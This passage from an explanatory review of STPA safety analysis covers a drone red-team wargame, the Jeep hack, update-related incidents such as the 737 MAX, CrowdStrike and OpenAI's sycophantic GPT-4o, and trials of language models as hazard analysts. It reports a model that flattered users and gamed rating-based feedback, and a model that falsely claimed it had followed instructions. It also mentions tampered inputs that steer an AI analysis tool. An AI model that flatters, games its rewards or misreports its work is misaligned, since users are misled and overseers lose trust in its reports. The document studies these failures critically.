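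Ten of the 21 attacks (48%) succeeded at least partly. This rate isn't the chance that a real attack would work, because a real attacker would choose the most promising attack and might need only one. The three complete successes therefore matter more than the overall rate.

Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of the unanticipated attacks succeeded, although this would be more useful than either total. If the blue team had not considered most of the successful attacks, it needed a better search for scenarios, whereas if it had anticipated most of them, it needed better defences. The figure would also help test the claim that fixing a weakness can stop attacks nobody has thought of. Of the 21 attacks, 11 were unanticipated and 11 failed, so at least one unanticipated attack must have failed. But that one could be the irrelevant attack, so the totals give almost no support to the claim.

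The outcomes are also partly judgements. The table has no "unknown" category, although the attack with deceptive patterns needed a practical test. The number of attacks that succeeded at least partly could be 9, 10 or 11, depending on how the researchers counted this attack and what a test would show. Tests of the other attacks might change the number further.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to consider the whole system rather than only the AI model. Their list of attacks is consistent with this. By a rough count, only five of the 20 target a language or vision model. Most of the others target the drones' sensors, navigation, power or communications, or the operator's attention, for example by producing more alerts than one person can handle. But jamming and collisions are obvious threats to a drone, and a red team with no special method might have written a similar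 list. To find out, the researchers would need a second red team with the same time and information but a different method, such as starting from the ATLAS catalogue. They would also need a second blue team to test whether STPA-Sec helps defenders more than another method does.

Their conclusion that a wargame can show which defences need real testing is better supported, because it doesn't depend on a comparison. In the exercise, people could settle by discussion whether the drones leave their route for a decoy, but not whether a trained model would still overlook a pattern. Making this distinction could also save work after an update. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red-team exercises, especially when the structure of an application changes. With a new vision model, the attack with deceptive patterns would need to be tested again, but the decoy would probably work as before,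 because it exploits the rule about investigating ambiguous signs.

### Two methods and a hacked Jeep

Lee and Madnick also tested the results of their study of self-driving fleets against a past attack. The study found that a missing update can be as unsafe as a false one. They call their method "cybersafety", but Lee calls it STPA-Sec in the 2018 MIT thesis on which the study is based, *A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles*.

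They first compared it with CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems). With CHASSIS, analysts draw diagrams of how people normally use a system and how information passes between its parts. They then add what a careless user or an attacker might do at each point. Lee and Madnick applied both methods to software updates sent to the vehicles over the air, and counted the requirements that each produced:

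| Type of requirement | STPA-Sec | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| The fleet operator's computer systems | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

The paper elsewhere gives the STPA-Sec total as 44, but either figure is about twice the CHASSIS total. The two methods' counts were much closer for vehicle design than for management, unsurprisingly, since the designers of CHASSIS did not intend it to cover outside organisations. The count also gives a broad policy the same weight as a specific technical measure. Lee and Madnick found CHASSIS stronger at layered defence, meaning ways to prevent and detect an attack at each component, and suggested using it in the later stages of an STPA-Sec analysis.

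The paper credits only CHASSIS with identifying wrong or outdated updates caused by human error. This is an awkward omission for STPA-Sec, which is supposed to cover accidents as well as attacks. The paper also lists tamper-proof design only under CHASSIS, but the STPA-Sec results later in the paper include a requirement for it, so the two lists may overlap.

For the back-test, the researchers then checked both lists against a past attack. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had shown that they could take remote control of a Jeep Cherokee, including its steering and brakes. They reached the car through a mobile network and altered software in its entertainment system, which let them send commands over an internal network that the steering and brakes also used.

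Lee and Madnick analysed this attack and named seven weaknesses, including the shared network, unencrypted messages and inadequate training. They then looked in the two lists for requirements that might have reduced each weakness. The STPA-Sec list had at least one for each of the seven, and the CHASSIS list had at least one for four. CHASSIS missed the shared network, the unsafe connection between the new entertainment system and that network, and vulnerable software that gave attackers a way in. The first two are nearly the same flaw, and if they count as one, STPA-Sec covers six out of six and CHASSIS four out of six.

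The researchers claim only that the STPA-Sec requirements would have made the Jeep attack harder, not impossible. They acknowledge that the attack differs from the fleet updates they studied, and attribute the match to how broad the requirements are.

### The problem of hindsight

Miller and Valasek's attack on the Jeep was public by 2015, three years before Lee completed the thesis, and Lee and Madnick describe it in their introduction as a reason for studying connected cars. The attack may therefore have influenced the requirements that they present as a test of foresight. One requirement is to keep safety-critical functions on a separate network, which is the best-known lesson of the Jeep attack. It appears under a scenario in which an overloaded network delays an update, next to advice about limiting file sizes. That scenario might have led an analyst to the requirement without any knowledge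 of the Jeep attack, but there is no way to tell whether it would have.

The list of weaknesses has a similar problem, because the researchers produced it with the same method they were testing. An analyst who examines an attack for inadequate control will describe it in those terms, and requirements written in the same terms will easily match that description. The analysis also noted that the driver had no adequate way to take back control of the car, but this isn't among the seven weaknesses in the final comparison.

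Broad requirements make a match even easier. For the unsafe connection to the entertainment system, the matching STPA-Sec requirement is to enforce a secure development process and check that developers follow it. That requirement would match almost any software flaw, whether or not the developers would have found this one.

The back-test lists 16 of the 48 STPA-Sec requirements and 8 of the 23 CHASSIS requirements as relevant to the Jeep, about a third of each set. These are only examples, so a full count might differ, but they give no sign that a typical STPA-Sec requirement was more relevant than a typical CHASSIS one. STPA-Sec had more matches because its list was longer, and a manufacturer would have had to pay for about twice as many requirements.

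A stronger back-test would use an analysis completed before the attack became public, or analysts who had never heard of it. The FAA evaluation came closer to this by hiding later engine failures from the participants. The list of weaknesses should also come from the attackers' reports, and the judges shouldn't know which method produced each requirement.

A wargame reduces the problem of hindsight if the blue team commits to its defences before hearing the red team's ideas. But the red team's attacks may work only in theory, whereas Miller and Valasek's worked on a real car.

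## Incidents that followed changes and updates

Repeating a hazard analysis takes time, so it matters whether accidents have followed changes that nobody analysed properly. Boeing, Google, CrowdStrike and OpenAI have had serious incidents after changing a working system or an existing design, and investigators or the companies have explained what went wrong. Security fixes may also be a risk, since a US official blamed them for one of a run of outages in November 2026.

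### CAST, the method for looking back

CAST is the companion to STPA for accidents that have already happened. Analysts start from the loss and draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they work out its responsibilities, the commands it gave or failed to give, the feedback it had, and why its decisions made sense given what it took to be true. They then look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments, and recommend changes. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, describes CAST as deliberately free of blame. Its users ask why and how an accident happened, not who was at fault. The proposed records would serve both this kind of analysis and the courts and insurers that still need to establish fault.

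CAST uses the same type of control structure as STPA, so a team that already has an STPA analysis can start investigating sooner. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* adds that the list of unsafe control actions can help staff contain the harm during an incident. It cites CAST investigations of the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, among others. Google uses CAST to review its own incidents, including one in which Google Maps misnamed cities.

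Rodrigo Rose, a graduate student at MIT, used CAST to analyse the Boeing 737 MAX crashes after the official investigations. Google's engineers describe their 2021 outage as a control problem. CrowdStrike, OpenAI and the US authorities did not use system theory in their accounts, so the control loops given for those cases are interpretations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to FAA conclusions quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, MCAS was activated by wrong data from a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The software did what its requirements specified,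 but the requirements were unsafe when the sensor data was wrong.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and greatly increased its power to lower the nose. The FAA later set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension to low speeds.

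MCAS and the pilots both controlled the stabiliser. Once MCAS could give stronger commands in more situations, safety depended more on the pilots noticing an unwanted command and countering it. Boeing assumed they would do so within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which the pilots should have been able to overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect. The reviewers found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times.

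*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) explains that the safety assessment stated that pilots would recognise continuous unwanted nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it. This relied on a further, unwritten assumption that a false MCAS command would be continuous. Instead, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and stopped. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The checklist described continuous movement, so a crew could reasonably have thought that it did not apply.

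The safety assessment also relied on a doubtful calculation to show that an unwanted MCAS command met the required probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the malfunction by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. The malfunction itself could therefore be as likely as one in 10,000. The reviewers thought the FAA had intended the one-in-1,000 figure for choosing test flights, and Rose questions whether the two events were independent. If an unwanted command can push an aircraft into those conditions, multiplying the two probabilities understates the danger.

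Boeing and the FAA carried out a kind of change-impact analysis. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess the changed parts of a design and any parts the change affects, but not the rest. The reviewers concluded that both had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or human factors. They recommended evaluating every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

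Reopening only part of an analysis, as the clinic does, saves effort, but it is safe only if the analyst correctly judges what the change affects. On the 737 MAX, this judgement was wrong.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the change, according to a timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, which the aviation news outlet AIN (2020) summarises. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA paid MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system. ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes* reports that the FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three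 months after the first crash.

The FAA had also handed much of the certification work to Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* puts Boeing's share at 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The technical reviewers didn't object to delegation itself, but they believed closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

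In a thesis of the same title, which Leveson supervised, Rose also applied STPA to the systems involved and found that it helped to identify and check assumptions about pilots. Most participants in the FAA's evaluation of STPA thought it would catch such problems more reliably than current practice. Rose and the participants all made these judgements after the crashes. STPA would also have needed an accurate description of MCAS, because analysts working from the outdated documents would have analysed an earlier design.

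### Google's quota cut

Google limits the computing resources that each of its internal services can use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the quota rightsizer lowers the quota. In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a major outage.

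Google's engineers, writing for USENIX, explain this as a control loop in which the rightsizer is the controller, lowering a quota is its control action, and the usage figure is its feedback. The rightsizer behaved as designed given that figure. Engineers had paid close attention to the rule for adjusting quotas but had a weaker understanding of how usage was calculated, even though the calculation combined data from several collectors in complicated ways.

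The waiting period was based on the assumption that a delay gives people a chance to act. The engineers quote four requirements for control from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. Staff could have intervened during those weeks but had no way to observe that a cut was pending. The nurse in the clinic example is in the same position.

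The system made this change automatically, so a review triggered by new software versions would have missed it. A leading indicator, such as an alert when a planned quota is far below a separate measurement of usage, might have worked better. Google's engineers do not say whether anyone analysed the rightsizer's hazards when the company introduced it, so the outage is better evidence for checking feedback than for repeating an analysis.

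### CrowdStrike's missing field

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, uses AI models to detect attacks. The faulty update contained configuration data describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for, and did not involve those models.

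CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new template for such data. The template had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every update had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so Falcon did not need to read a value there. The July update required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

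Several checks could have exposed the mismatch:

| Check | Why it found nothing |
|---|---|
| Building the software | Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | The test data matched any value |
| Earlier updates in customers' hands | They also used wildcards, and worked |
| Validation of the July update | The validator assumed that Falcon would receive 21 values |

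In STPA's terms, CrowdStrike was the controller, and releasing an update was its control action. Its process model was wrong because the validator worked from a definition that did not match the code on customers' computers. The July update added no new command or feedback, so the control structure stayed the same. An impact analysis triggered by changes to the control structure would have missed the update, as it would miss a replacement language model at the clinic.

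CrowdStrike could have prevented this crash without a hazard analysis by comparing two numbers, a check it now runs when it builds the software. STPA would probably have been more useful for the decision to release the update without a staged rollout. An analyst who knew nothing about the 21st field could still ask when it would be unsafe to send new data to every customer at once, and suggest releasing it in stages. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive these updates.

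### OpenAI's over-agreeable model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

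A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what had changed in training. OpenAI rates a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

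Training is a control loop in which reward signals provide feedback about the model's behaviour. The update changed that feedback on the assumption that improvements tested separately would still help when combined. The instructions in the English reactor were also dangerous in combination, although each was reasonable on its own.

A second loop governed the release, with OpenAI's managers as the controller and the test results as their feedback. Most of that feedback was good:

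- Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

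OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also less independent than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and the trial used similar ratings to judge the result. A model that had learned to get high ratings by agreeing with people could do well in both training and the trial.

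OpenAI already had the relevant safety constraint, because its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The failure was therefore as much in not linking the constraint to a test as in not foreseeing the hazard. A script that listed every constraint without a test, like those Codethink's Paul Albertella describes, would have flagged this one if someone had entered it in the analysis.

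OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and says it will now block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. It also admits that it did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. A business that relied on ChatGPT would therefore have had little reason to repeat its own analysis.

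### Patching too late and patching too fast

In October 2026 researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The flaws could let attackers take control of servers, so organisations hurried to install fixes. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, carried by KSL, November 2026) reports that some systems failed to come back up as expected after patching, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this caused the NSA outage.

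The NSA referred to scheduled routine maintenance, and Clayton told Congress that the cause was "routine upgrades", according to ACS's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. The accounts may be compatible, since an agency can install an urgent fix during scheduled maintenance. But they are brief official statements and have none of the technical detail in CrowdStrike's report.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the FAA also had outages that month. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents were not involved. Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but was still possible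 (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026).

If Clayton's explanation is right, the NSA outage is the counterpart of a missing security update, which Lee and Madnick list as unsafe for self-driving fleets. In a grid for the command "install the patch", one cell would read "the staff do not install the patch when attackers can use the flaw" and another "the staff install the patch before anyone has checked that the system will restart", and an organisation can face both risks on the same day.

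Waiting to install a patch also becomes more dangerous once the patch is public. Google has reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Senator Mark Warner described enormous pressure on companies and agencies to patch many systems immediately, often all at once. But if every system gets the same patch at once, a fault in it can disable them all.

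CrowdStrike's remedy, a staged release, involves the same conflict. If an organisation patches its servers in four groups, two days apart, the last group stays exposed for six days. That delay may be acceptable for a new feature but not for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using. The organisation can reduce both dangers by preparing a standby system or a quick way back to the old version, but these also need testing. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that some systems had to hand their work to others and that these handoffs had not always gone as expected.

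Nobody can carry out a full STPA in the few hours before an urgent patch, but an organisation can prepare earlier by analysing the command to install one, agreeing which systems can go down together, and rehearsing the handoffs. It will probably need to do this soon. In a CNN interview quoted in Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026), Clayton said further interruptions were certain as organisations upgraded old systems.

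### The updates that went well

Root cause analyses are published only for updates that went wrong, so these incidents cannot show how much repeating a hazard analysis reduces risk. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, repeats its hazard analysis for 100 of them, and skips it for the other 900. If 1% of the changes in each group cause an incident, nine of the ten incidents will follow a skipped analysis, even though skipping it did not raise the incident rate.

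Testers' warnings are also hard to interpret without knowing how often testers raise them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The testers' feeling in April that something was slightly off should have stopped the release if they had felt it only that once, but it was of little use to managers if they had felt it before most of the updates. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which was true.

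Hindsight also makes the important assumption easy to pick out. The certification of the 737 MAX produced many long documents, and an analyst in 2016 would have had to notice one unwritten assumption among all the others. The official reviews establish that documents were out of date and that key people lacked information, and these findings don't depend on guessing what an analyst would have noticed.

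Companies could collect better evidence by recording, for each change they release, which scenarios the analysts reopened, what the analysts predicted, and what happened, even if there was no incident. Serious incidents are too rare for most companies to learn much from counting them, but rollbacks and near misses are more common. A company that released several updates a week could compare how often these followed changes with and without a repeated analysis, provided that it did not reserve the analysis for the changes it already considered most dangerous.

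## Experiments with language models as hazard analysts

When the clinic's supplier replaced the language model, the analysts had to reopen at least 17 broad scenarios, and they would have to do so again at the next replacement. If a language model could do most of this work, the clinic could repeat its analysis for every release. It would save more work on larger systems, because each control action can add several UCAs and loss scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, note that 20 control actions can produce 80 UCAs, one of each type for each action, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each UCA.

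Researchers have tried language models on every step of STPA, from listing losses to writing scenarios and linking them to hazards. In the simplest arrangement, a model works alone from a prompt. In others, a person reviews the model's output, ordinary software gives the model a grid to fill in, or the software compares answers from several models.

### Models working alone

In an early trial, described in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first list included a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system. Thomas explained the required form, but ChatGPT listed more component failures and said they followed the guidelines. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, it had produced two hazards.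 Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA can learn this step in 20 to 30 minutes and complete it in another 10 to 20.

Most of the wrong answers in Thomas's trial would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA, and newer models still make this kind of error. The trial is otherwise mainly of historical interest, because Thomas used plain prompts and a 2024 model.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already tried ChatGPT on a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out an assessment alone, using both STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how everyday variations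 in people's work can combine. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers.

The failure to follow up is particularly damaging in STPA because it breaks traceability. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* similarly warns that a single request for a list of hazards often gives inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace. Mark Sujan, who worked with Kaya, was more hopeful about using a model for FRAM when an analyst guides it through a conversation. He, Slater and Crumpton did this with examples from healthcare and aviation in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*

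### A model with a human reviewer

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the losses, hazards and control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, including the diagram as an image. They asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios, then had people familiar with STPA grade them:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
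| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is hard to believe. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 led to hazards that were on the list but came from other examples in the STPA handbook. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The graders marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the task was to analyze an aircraft's brakes. Without them, the useful share falls to 27 of 50, or 54%. Several of the published scenarios also give only one cause, such as a structural failure of the wing, which is a common mistake. The brake example also came from the handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

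The test of linking hazards to losses is more informative. The researchers took 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss from five of the handbook's examples and asked GPT-4o whether each pair should be linked. It found every link in the handbook but also proposed extra ones. For a radiation therapy machine, it proposed eight links, four of which are in the handbook. At least one of the extra links was right, the one between a bystander's exposure to radiation and physical injury to a patient or bystander. A model that proposes too many links is useful if someone checks them, since deleting a wrong link is easier than noticing a missing one.

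Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose a similar division of labour for ordinary software developers. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders, then 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

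One hazard was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Others were weaker, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing solution. The list of 50 hazards was also at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas advise. Generating hazards took almost no effort, but someone still had to decide which ones mattered. The researchers took three further, leaving out the dangerous trails: poor personalization, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent.

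Hong and colleagues also treated replacing the app's language model as a control action. In one UCA, data scientists upgrade the model without a thorough analysis. In the matching scenario, they rely on the new version's general improvements and don't check how it works with the service that supplies the trail data. The clinic's second update carries the same risk. Hong and colleagues argued for the approach and illustrated it, but did not measure how many of GPT-4o's suggestions were correct.

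There is a little evidence that experts using generative AI get better results from an STPA than either experts or AI alone. The newsletter of the SCSC, a club for safety engineers, describes a talk by Ben Fulford that reported this result.

### Grids, repeated questions and votes

A language model asked for "all" the unsafe control actions tends to stop after a few. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) tested this on descriptions of 100 patented devices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max. Without a grid of combinations to work through, the models averaged four cases per device. When software generated every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action and prompted the models about each one, the average rose to 111.

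The quality of the grid depends on the list of components behind it. With one question, the models found 66% of the components. Chen and Fleming then combined the answers to differently worded questions, which found 88% with two questions and 92% with four. If the answers had been independent, four questions would have found about 99%, because all four would miss a component only 0.34^4 of the time. The shortfall suggests that the models repeatedly overlook some of the same components and that asking again does little to find them.

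Asking more questions also lowered the share of listed items that were correct from 57% to 17%, mostly because the models gave one part several names, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". Chen and Fleming had the model vote four times on each item and merge the duplicates. This raised the correct share to 74%, but the votes also removed real components, so the share of real components found dropped to 81%. The grid was then missing nearly one component in five, and no later step would cover the unsafe actions of those components.

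Fleming's group later built a tool that applies the same idea to the standard STPA grid. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, let the model propose the losses, hazards and control structure. Software then creates a slot for each of the four types of UCA for every control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. A model can't skip a type or leave out a link by accident. The researchers tried five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system:

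| Model | Average UCA slots per system | Average constraints per system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 177 |

Tetteh and colleagues call the result complete by construction, but it is complete only for the control structure that the model drew. Each control action has four slots, so GPT-4o must have proposed about 11 actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. GPT-4o may have missed important commands, or Claude Sonnet 4 may have divided the same commands into smaller ones. The counts are not enough to tell which, and no safety engineer independently graded the analyses.

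Results from a single model were steadier. When the researchers repeated the runs, the number of UCAs usually varied by less than 12%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical counts each time. Variation of this size still matters to a clinic comparing releases. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 UCAs over three analyses of one unchanged system, with a standard deviation of 17. If the clinic's new release had 15 fewer UCAs than the old one, the drop might only reflect variation between runs. In *From Guardrails to Workflows*, Hildebrandt gives such inconsistency as one reason AI-generated material is not yet acceptable in safety-critical domains, but sees promise in models as assistants.

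The clinic could avoid the problem by keeping its existing analysis and using the model only on the parts that need review after a change. For the prescription tool, the model would fill four new slots instead of generating the whole grid again.

### STPA applied to the analysis tool

A tool that helps with safety analysis can contribute to an accident, so Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers in this "meta-STPA" are the language model, the software that checks its output, the software that compares several models, the gate that controls whether a report can leave the tool, and the engineer. One unsafe control action is emailing a report while the checks still show errors. In one scenario, a tampered description of the system steers the analysis away from a hazard.

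From this, the researchers derived eight rules for running the tool, such as logging every call to a model, recording the model's version, and blocking export of any report that fails the checks unless an engineer gives a written reason. Another 21 rules cover the model's analysis, such as considering all four types of UCA and never inventing a safety standard.

To test the 21 rules, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as invented citations or missing types of UCA, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of requests with fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. General principles about being helpful and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so the test is stronger evidence that the model followed the rules than that its analyses were safer.

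The other main result from Tetteh and colleagues is weaker. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analyzed the tool, keyword searches found all eight running rules reflected in their output, compared with three for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The prompt already contained the eight rules and told the model which UCAs to raise for most of them, so the stronger models may have just followed instructions better. The researchers instead take the result as evidence that a strong model can derive the rules from the tool's design. In one run with no rules in the prompt, the two weaker models covered six of the eight, more than they did with the rules. An earlier run had suggested the opposite, but the researchers report that this finding disappeared when they repeated the run under controlled settings.

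Their claim that nobody had analyzed such tools before isn't quite right. In 2024, Thomas sketched an STPA of a person supervising ChatGPT, and Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, used STPA to study how these tools behave and how engineers interact with them. The newer work adds software that enforces the resulting constraints.

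### Newer models and the details that matter

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest one named in the STPA studies, and AI companies have since released stronger models that the studies didn't test. The problem Thomas had with the form of hazards has largely gone away. When Opus 4.8 analyzed the tool, it filled 156 slots, each with a link to a hazard and a constraint, although the software guaranteed part of this.

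A test of more recent models suggests that missed context has lasted longer. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on cases from real car projects. The task was hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) rather than STPA. In HARA, engineers describe a dangerous event and rate its risk. All 3,000 cases in the collection concern one malfunction, a car that accelerates or drives when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations.

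Given three worked examples, the models scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for naming who was at risk. No model averaged more than 0.20 for reproducing the chain of events and the circumstances in the experts' descriptions. The models tended to leave out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The published summary of that scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have been given that detail, but it was given the distance.

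The models also did poorly at rating risk. GPT-5.5 scored best on a measure that weights rare and common risk levels equally, but it chose the right level in only 42% of cases. A few simple rules written by the researchers beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Telling the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety requirements, a dangerous error, from 15% to 41%. In STPA, poor risk rating matters mainly if a team asks a model which scenarios to fix first.

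Details missing from the system description matter more. A model might well identify the danger to the clinic's patient with the headache if the description mentioned the nightly refresh, but it can't infer that schedule from a diagram arrow labelled "record summary".

### Reviewers who trust the draft

Most proposals rely on a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes. Thomas's sketch lists ways this can fail. A reviewer who receives many results at once may look only for mistakes people usually make and miss the unfamiliar ones a model makes. ChatGPT could also correctly recite the common mistakes described in the handbook but wrongly claim to have avoided them, which might reassure a reviewer enough to stop checking too soon.

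Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the worst effect of an AI-written draft is to keep reviewers from thinking of other hazards. The draft suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant, and checking it leaves less time to find others. Reviewers may also doubt a hazard that the model didn't list, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the review. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft. The paper's model is theoretical but draws on experiments in other fields. In one experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

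Under Siddique's remedies, the analyst either finishes a list before seeing the model's and then asks the model to find gaps, or works separately from the model and has a lead analyst merge the results. Both arrangements protect the analyst's own thinking but save little of the analyst's time, and saving time was the reason for using a model. This conflict is less severe for updates because the clinic's analysts already have a list they wrote themselves. They can note what they expect a change to affect and then compare their notes with the model's suggestions.

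### Which checks catch which failures

No single check covers all these problems:

| Failure | Check that can catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but generic hazards | An expert on the system asks what each entry would change in the design | Specific hazards that nobody listed |
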